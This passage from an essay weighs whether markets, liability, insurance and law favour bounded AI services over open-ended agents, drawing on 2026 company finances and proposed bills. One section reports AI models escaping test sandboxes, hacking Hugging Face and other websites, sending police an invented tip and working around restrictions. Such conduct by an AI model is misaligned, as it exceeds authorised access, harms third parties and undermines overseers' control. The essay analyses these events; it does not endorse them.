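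Fletcher and Khan argue that companies choose definitions that suit their business, so those definitions are weak evidence of what the companies will build. The companies' researchers haven't settled on one design. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including a large collective of agents.

### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts in October 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text a model processes, and the rest from subscriptions.

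Payment by use doesn't separate chat from agents, because it covers both single questions sent to a model and a coding agent's long sessions. The clearest figure for agents is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives the company's total revenue for that quarter as $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly 13%. The share from all agents was probably much higher, because many customers build their own agents on what Anthropic calls its "agentic development environment".

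Agents for other office work are newer, and customers spend less on them. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other programs. Anthropic released an early version in January 2026 and says people adopted it faster than they did Claude Code. But large organisations pay less than $75 a month on average for each user who doesn't write code, which suggests that few of these users run an agent all day. In September Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chatbot, so that a user can start with a question and go on to a long task in the same conversation. This will make revenue from chat and agents even harder to tell apart.

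OpenAI started with chat, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. But OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Demand for direct access to its models also grew. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models it released in October, costs half as much as two others in the range, and OpenAI aims it at work such as processing invoices and entering data.

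| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Main customers | Businesses | Businesses (more than half) |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

OpenAI is far from profitable, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* and Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* points out that the two companies count revenue differently, so their figures aren't fully comparable. Still, the company that depends more on coding agents has higher revenue and much smaller losses.

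Demand is also narrower than it looks from the totals. About 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, but *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimates that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Those developers are buying training data, so their spending is little evidence of demand for agents.

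Agents have also changed how Anthropic charges. It used to charge large organisations a flat monthly fee of $40 or $200 per user, which worked while most people used only a small part of what they paid for. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that automated programs can use far more than a person can. Anthropic now charges $10 or $20 a month for access and bills usage separately.

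A customer who pays for every step has a reason to give the agent a clear task and a budget, and to stop it when the work is done, but the developer earns more if the agent keeps running. So far developers seem to be following customers' preferences, since Anthropic advertised its newest model by saying it cut the cost of a task by about 40%.

### How autonomous are the agents on sale?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the market, documents 30 widely used agents. Twelve are chat programs that can use tools, five operate a web browser, and thirteen automate work inside companies. The index grades their autonomy on a five-level scale by what is left for the user to do. At level 1, the user directs the work and the AI helps on request. At level 4, the user only approves certain steps, and at level 5, the user can only watch the agent or stop it.

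The chat programs were at levels 1 to 3, since they usually waited for the user after each reply. The browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, and gave users few chances to step in once a task had begun. The company agents were at level 1 or 2 while an employee set them up in detail, but could then run at levels 3 to 5, starting whenever an email arrived or a record changed.

By the end of 2025, customers could already buy agents that worked without a person approving each step. But the scale measures only how much a person is involved, so an agent with a high grade can still have a narrow goal. A level 5 agent that files expense claims, for example, has a narrower goal than a level 1 chatbot that helps a president plan a war. The index supports the view that there is demand for AI that acts, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants to give AI an open-ended goal.

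Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a few general models supplied most of the intelligence. Other companies turned those models into products for particular jobs. If one of the three developers made its model better at pursuing long-term goals, many of these products would gain that ability at once, whether or not their buyers had asked for it.

### Are investors paying for superintelligence?

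Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, and that the opening price valued it at about $2 trillion. That is roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which suggests that investors are paying for far more than its present business.

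Investors don't have to expect superintelligence, though. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, and thinks the company will then be worth 25 times its annual profit. Anthropic would have to be worth about $5.2 trillion and make a profit of about $207 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $690 billion, ten times the present rate. Revenue would have to grow by 26% a year, assuming the company issues no new shares. That would be hard to sustain for ten years, but it's far slower than Anthropic's recent growth, and $690 billion is about 0.6% of what the world economy produces today. A company selling bounded work could conceivably reach that revenue.

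Another investor might pay the same price because they see a 5% chance that the company will build superintelligence and be worth $20 trillion, and a 95% chance that it will be worth $1 trillion. Those odds also give an expected value of about $2 trillion. We can't tell from the share price which of the two investors is typical.

In February 2026, *Fortune* linked a trillion-dollar fall in share prices, mainly those of companies that sell software and data, to Claude. Kolt sees the fall as a sign that investors take superintelligence seriously, but they would have sold those shares even if they expected only cheap agents that did the same work.

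Anthropic's spending is more revealing than its share price. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. So most of the computing goes into building future products. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers.

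But a developer that wanted to sell only bounded services would also have to spend heavily on research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold every year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity that many suppliers can offer. If a developer stopped improving its models, cheaper rivals would soon offer everything it sold. OpenAI has already cut its prices to win back customers.

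Some of the research money pays for AI that improves AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using each model to build a better one, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April 2026, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has been worth more than its staff's pay, excluding shares. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

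Improving AI is the closest thing in the accounts to a job that calls for an open-ended agent, because nobody can say when it will be finished. For now, Anthropic keeps responsibility for the overall goal and gives its agents parts of the work, as Drexler expected. A company that believes its survival depends on speed has a strong reason to give agents responsibility for more of the goal if that turns out to be faster.

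Future bills add to the pressure on Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, slightly more than its current annual revenue. Understanding AI concludes that revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to cover these commitments. If sales of coding agents level off before then, Anthropic will need to sell other work, and longer jobs with less supervision are an obvious option.

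### Scientist AI

A few well-known researchers are trying to build powerful AI that doesn't pursue goals. The most ambitious proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

The system has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by consulting all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that the data support. If someone asks how likely an action is to cause harm, the answer is:

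P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Scientist AI estimates risk by adding up the risk under each theory, weighted by the probability that the theory is right. Suppose two theories of how a chemical plant works fit the data. Under the first, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk of opening a certain valve is 0.1%. Under the second, which has a 10% chance of being right, the risk is 30%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report a risk of 0.1%, while Scientist AI would report about 3%. If the plant's owners accept a risk of no more than 1%, they would keep the valve shut based on Scientist AI's estimate.

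Training would score Scientist AI on how accurate its probabilities are, and never on what people do after reading them. This is meant to remove an oracle's motive to steer its users towards easier questions, which Bostrom worried about. The design is also meant to address Gwern's objection that a program trained on human writing learns to imitate people with aims. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it is true.

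The main technical doubt about Scientist AI is that no computer can consider every possible theory. A neural network would have to approximate the answer, and the system would be only as safe as that approximation. Tallinn's old objection to tools also applies, since a short program could turn an excellent predictor into an agent. Even a perfect Scientist AI would therefore need controls on who could use it and how.

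Bengio doesn't expect it to compete with agents at everything. One proposed use is in science, where it would suggest explanations and experiments for people to test. Not acting might matter little there, since laboratories often have to wait for results anyway. Another is as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those too likely to cause harm, which would make agent companies its customers. A market for guardrails already exists in a sense, because Anthropic runs an automatic check on everything its internal agents do. But a guardrail has to be quick, and Bengio told *The Guardian* that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it would be expensive to keep up with the leading agents.

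In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so LawZero's starting money would have lasted less than a day at that rate. Bengio planned to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. The 2025 proposal is mostly a design and a research plan. An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), derives limits on the risk of harm from the most pessimistic theory that still fits the data. Neither paper tests a system anywhere near the size of a commercial model.

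The gap in funding shows which approach investors prefer, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work less well. A non-profit can't promise its donors a share of the profits. A guardrail also protects people who aren't its customers, and markets usually underpay for that kind of protection.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has far more money than LawZero and a less radical proposal. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes very capable systems that work within limits, mostly on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. It rejects building an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

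The first example comes from medicine. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, until it is ready to make a diagnosis. A single language model plays a panel of doctors, in which one lists possible diseases, another chooses tests, and others challenge the leading diagnosis or watch the cost.

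Using OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% when it could spend more on tests. Experienced doctors diagnosed 20%, though they were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. Still, the system is a good example of what Drexler calls a service, and it shows that AI can be far better than an unaided person at a valuable task and still stop when the task is done.

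However, this specialised system is built on a general model, and Microsoft's method also works with other companies' models. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone, isn't confined to one field. So even Microsoft's bounded products depend on general models that somebody else could turn into open-ended agents.

Microsoft is also helping to pay for those models. It has long been one of OpenAI's main backers, and it joined a group of companies that invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the share sale. Anthropic has promised to spend about $45 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft didn't give a budget when it announced the new team, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its money supports the humanist approach. Its investments suggest it wants to profit whichever approach wins.

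### Customers or founders?

Customers pay billions of dollars a year for agents that finish bounded tasks. Many buy again, and suppliers compete on the cost of each task. The evidence that customers want open-ended agents is much weaker. Companies do let agents watch for problems indefinitely, and some would surely buy a machine that reliably made money by itself. No developer can yet offer one that works, so its absence from the market is little evidence about demand.

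Customers may not set the direction at all. OpenAI adopted its charter four years before it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had nothing to sell when it was founded to build advanced AI safely. Their founders chose these aims because they believed very powerful AI was coming and wanted to be the ones to build it, not because customers asked for it. Drexler thought a similar motive might produce general agents even if they added little value.

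Anthropic's founders also have the power to act on their beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. This could make the company more careful than its investors would like. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to ensure its systems were safe, and said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The same structure would let the founders build an open-ended agent that no customer had ordered.

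The founders still need money, so customers have had a lot of influence over how they pursue superintelligence. Anthropic grew quickly because it trained its models for programming early on and programmers were willing to pay for them. OpenAI turned to agents for office work after falling behind. If customers had wanted only chatbots, both companies would probably still have pursued superintelligence, but with less money and with models that had less practice at taking actions.

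The two explanations differ on what will happen if services supply nearly everything customers want. If customers set the direction of development, developers will have little reason to go further. If founders set it, developers will use the profits from services to do so anyway. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had nearly $11 billion, about two thirds of its revenue, left after the costs of serving customers, paying partners and marketing. It spent most of that on research.

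## Could accidents, liability or law outweigh the advantage of agents?

When a developer decides whether to build an agent, it counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If the agent crashes a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, and the developer pays whatever a court, a regulator or its own customers can make it pay. The more of the loss the developer has to pay, the larger the agent's advantage over AI services must be to make it worth building.

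### Who pays for the harm?

Under the earlier decision rule, a developer builds an open-ended agent if the value it adds beyond services exceeds the cost of building it plus the losses the developer expects to bear. Call those losses bH, where H is the expected harm to everyone and b is the share that falls on the developer. The developer then builds the agent if:

(1 − f)V > D + bH

Suppose an agent would add $5 billion to what services already supply, cost $1 billion to build and cause expected harm of $20 billion.

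| Share of harm the developer bears | Expected losses | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | Nothing |
| 50% | $10 billion | −$6 billion |
| 100% | $20 billion | −$16 billion |

If the developer has to pay for 10% of the harm its agent causes, it earns $2 billion from an agent that leaves the world $16 billion worse off. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it would lose that $16 billion itself, so it sticks to services.

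Making developers liable for everything may not raise b to 100%, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the $20 billion is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe, and the developer is worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was when its shares began trading. The catastrophe would bankrupt the company after it had paid a tenth of the damage. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it builds the agent even though the law makes it fully liable. If the same $20 billion consisted of 20,000 accidents costing $1 million each, the company could pay for all of them and wouldn't build the agent. Liability works better against common accidents than against catastrophes, where a government would have to act before the agent is running.

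Services also cause accidents, but a rule that applied to both agents and services would still favour services if they did less damage. If services doing the same work caused $4 billion of expected harm, full liability for both would cost the agent's developer $16 billion more than the services' developer.

### What the accidents of 2026 cost

The best-known accident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay isolated. In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message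 board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. On 20 September another model exploited a badly configured server to escape its offline training environment, and the company stopped frontier training until 1 October, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

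Anthropic found similar problems. On 23 July it began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes less serious cases on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands and finish a calculation. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police filtered out the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

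These responses delayed the companies only briefly. The September pause lasted 11 days. GPT-6 Astra came out about two weeks after OpenAI announced the August pause, and two more models followed in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, less than two months later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies talk about "pacing" their work but neither is stopping.

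Customers didn't stop buying either. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included the Hugging Face disclosure and both training pauses. Revenue might have grown faster without them. Anthropic held its record share sale about six weeks after its October report.

Monitoring is a more lasting cost. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. Suppose £100 spent on services produces £100 worth of work, while £100 spent on an agent produces £110 worth. If computing is the whole cost and only the agent needs monitoring, the agent's bill rises to £120, so it produces about £92 worth of work for every £100 spent. An agent would have to be more than 20% more efficient than services to keep its advantage. But OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most of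 their uses, so services built on those models would bear much of the same cost.

OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that making agents safer may also make them less capable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't stay well enough within its scope and authorisation. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a "trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Anthropic likewise describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, where Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

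Customers want an agent that keeps going when a tool fails, and these agents caused trouble through the same persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) had already warned that persistence helps long-running models solve hard problems but also gives them more chances to do something unwanted. Anthropic is now fixing or removing training exercises that rewarded Claude for getting around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. An agent that stops and asks more often will be safer but will lose some of its advantage over a fixed workflow.

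That loss would affect AI that takes actions, whether or not its goal is open-ended. The Claude models were filling in forms and running analyses, which are bounded tasks, so a service with internet access could have done the same damage.

Developers may also find ways to keep most of the advantage of agents. OpenAI now trains its agents on a stored copy of part of the web, where they can still learn to browse and use programs, and it considers live internet access unnecessary for training and most evaluations. A stored copy should work well for teaching an agent to fill in a form, but less well for teaching it to run a business, because the customers and competitors in the copy don't react to what the agent does.

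### Managers, customers and insurers

Even a safe and profitable agent has to fit into organisations built for people. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a comment for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the economist Kevin Bryan ranks five obstacles from easiest to hardest. A company must explain the task to the agent and make sure the agent really tries to do it. The agent must then succeed among other people and agents who react to it, and get the information and help it needs from them. Finally, partners, customers and regulators must let it act.

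Bryan expects the last three to delay the benefits of agents, perhaps by many years, because they depend on institutions. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. But the larger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, which needed new ploughs, mechanics, grain stores and power grids. Thirty years later, the farmer would still have been waiting for many of them.

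Services are easier to adopt than agents. A worker can try out a chatbot alone, much as the farmer could swap a gas lamp for an electric one. But an agent that chose a car maker's suppliers would need information about the rest of the company's plans. It would have to get this from employees whose careers depend on its decision and who may mislead it. The agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any person could follow, but Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for terms they can't understand.

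New companies could avoid some of these problems by organising around agents from the start, though suppliers and regulators would still have to accept them. Bryan wants institutions to adapt faster and sees the barriers as temporary. Even temporary barriers matter to Drexler's argument, because they give services more time to provide value that an agent's developer would otherwise have profited from.

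Customers also want somebody to answer for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was small and the chatbot only gave advice, but the principle would matter much more for an agent that controls a company's bank account. A seller can fairly easily guarantee a bounded result, such as a correct tax return, but few would guarantee that an agent will run a company well for five years.

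Companies could pay a yearly premium to insure against the risk, but insurers are wary. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. One reason is that a fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If they all run the same model and their losses come only from a fault that hits them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer must have far more money available to cover claims.

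Nearly all the agents on sale run on models from three developers, so this danger is real. It also applies to services built on the same models, and one of Berkley's proposed exclusions covered any use of AI. Insurers would favour services only if they had evidence that services caused fewer or smaller losses, and few records exist yet to show this.

### Which laws would treat agents differently?

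In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the danger a "hoax" in response. If a law slowed every company, none would have to fear losing customers to the others. Senator Adam Schiff makes this argument in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, saying that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain when careful companies fall behind.

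*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress by early December for regulating the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither of these two bills is mainly about whether a model works as an agent.

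The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closer to separating agents from services. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An AI that only gives advice takes few actions, so this liability would fall mainly on developers of agents. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

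A law requiring human oversight could remove much of the advantage that agents gain by working without it. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators in September that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. If the law required detailed supervision anyway, agents would have to wait for their supervisors. A company that complied would not be at a disadvantage to American rivals under the same rule, but it might be to foreign ones.

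Other proposals mention agents by name. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would expose developers to liability, including criminal charges, if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the act would also cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Both bills would apply to a coding agent that repairs one fault and stops, so they would restrict many of Drexler's services as well.

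| Proposal | What it regulates | Different treatment for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models and their unintended actions | In practice, for AI that acts |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents | Yes, for any AI that acts |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Tracking and control of agents | Yes, through guidelines |
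| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban | Superintelligence | No |
| EU high-risk duties | Sensitive uses, such as hiring | No |

A law can easily fail to distinguish services from agents. The ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. A full set of superhuman services might meet that definition if a court counted it as one system, and the ban would then give developers no reason to choose services over agents.

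General liability laws also treat agents and AI services alike on paper. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to software that makes recommendations as well as to software that acts, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Such laws could still discourage developers from building agents if agents cause more harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties real consequences. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new bills in American states put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the fight over California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

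The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use, so a service that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an agent told to increase a shop's profits may not be. The duties for high-risk systems, which include letting a person interrupt them, were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The EU's new rules on defective products apply sooner, to goods sold after 9 December 2026. They count software as a product and make no exception for AI that keeps learning after its release.

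Timing is a problem in America too. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passing, while OpenAI released at least five models between September and November 2026. Trump has also repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Anthropic has circulated a milder draft bill. It would let a judge halt a model only to prevent an imminent disaster that might cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed accident has caused harm on that scale.

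But governments can sometimes intervene without a new law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the suspension lasted longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses.

### Tegmark's case for controllable tools

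Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should allow only AI that people can control. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls this "tool AI" and expects it to provide nearly everything people hope for from AI. The term covers systems that act, as long as they stay under control and serve specific goals, so it includes most of Drexler's services. It is much broader than the Scientist AI that LawZero is developing, which would not act.

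Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people. If that is right, a country that wins the race to build it gains nothing, because it loses control along with everyone else. The United States and China would therefore each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building it, even if they don't trust each other. They could use safety standards like those for new medicines, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Once both had such standards, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else.

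This makes cooperation much easier than in an ordinary arms race, but only if both governments think loss of control is very likely. In the earlier example of a race with a large advantage, a team whose rival already had an agent would build its own even at a 75% risk of disaster. Self-interest would therefore be unlikely to hold back a government that put the risk at 20%.

Opponents of a slowdown usually object that rivals abroad would not comply, and that China would overtake the United States. People worried about AI share some of this concern. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes development moving to countries with fewer safeguards as the worst potential effect of an American moratorium on data centres.

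Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* gives a reason to doubt that China would always be the less careful country. Chinese companies release powerful models for anyone to download, but models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would endanger China too. Reuters reported in July that the Chinese government was considering limits on advanced models. But a government worried about hackers could still want an open-ended agent for itself, so this is better evidence about public releases than about secret projects.

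### Missile defences and multiple warheads

The Cold War tests the objection, because the United States and the Soviet Union restrained one weapon but not another in the same years. In 1972 they agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles, although a country able to shoot down its enemy's missiles would have had an enormous advantage. Each side accepted a limit of two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

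The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted the radar under construction in 1983, and Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, since one illegal radar did not make the Soviet Union safe from attack.

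The United States and the Soviet Union failed to restrain missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. The Americans first tested them in 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970, while arms talks were under way. The Americans proposed a ban that required inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets proposed one that would have let them continue testing and catch up. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and by 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying its own missiles of this kind. Henry Kissinger, who had been the U.S. national security adviser, later regretted not thinking harder about what a world with these missiles would be like.

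The rivals were the same in both cases, so mistrust alone can't explain the difference. Missile defences needed large radars that took years to build and were visible from space, and an enemy could often defeat them more cheaply by adding warheads. Multiple warheads were useful immediately, and satellites couldn't count how many were inside a missile. The Americans also had a lead in this technology that they didn't want to give up.

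A country would lose little by renouncing open-ended agents if services supplied nearly all the value, so it could tolerate some cheating, as the United States did over the radar. But if agents had a large advantage over services, the country that was ahead in developing them would have the same reason to refuse a ban that the United States had to refuse one on multiple warheads.

Open-ended agents would also be hard to detect. The same model on the same chips could repair software in the morning and pursue an open-ended goal in the afternoon, and nobody outside the data centre would see a difference. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make. Governments could therefore check compliance with a limit on training more easily than with a ban on open-ended goals, but the limit would hold back services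 as well.
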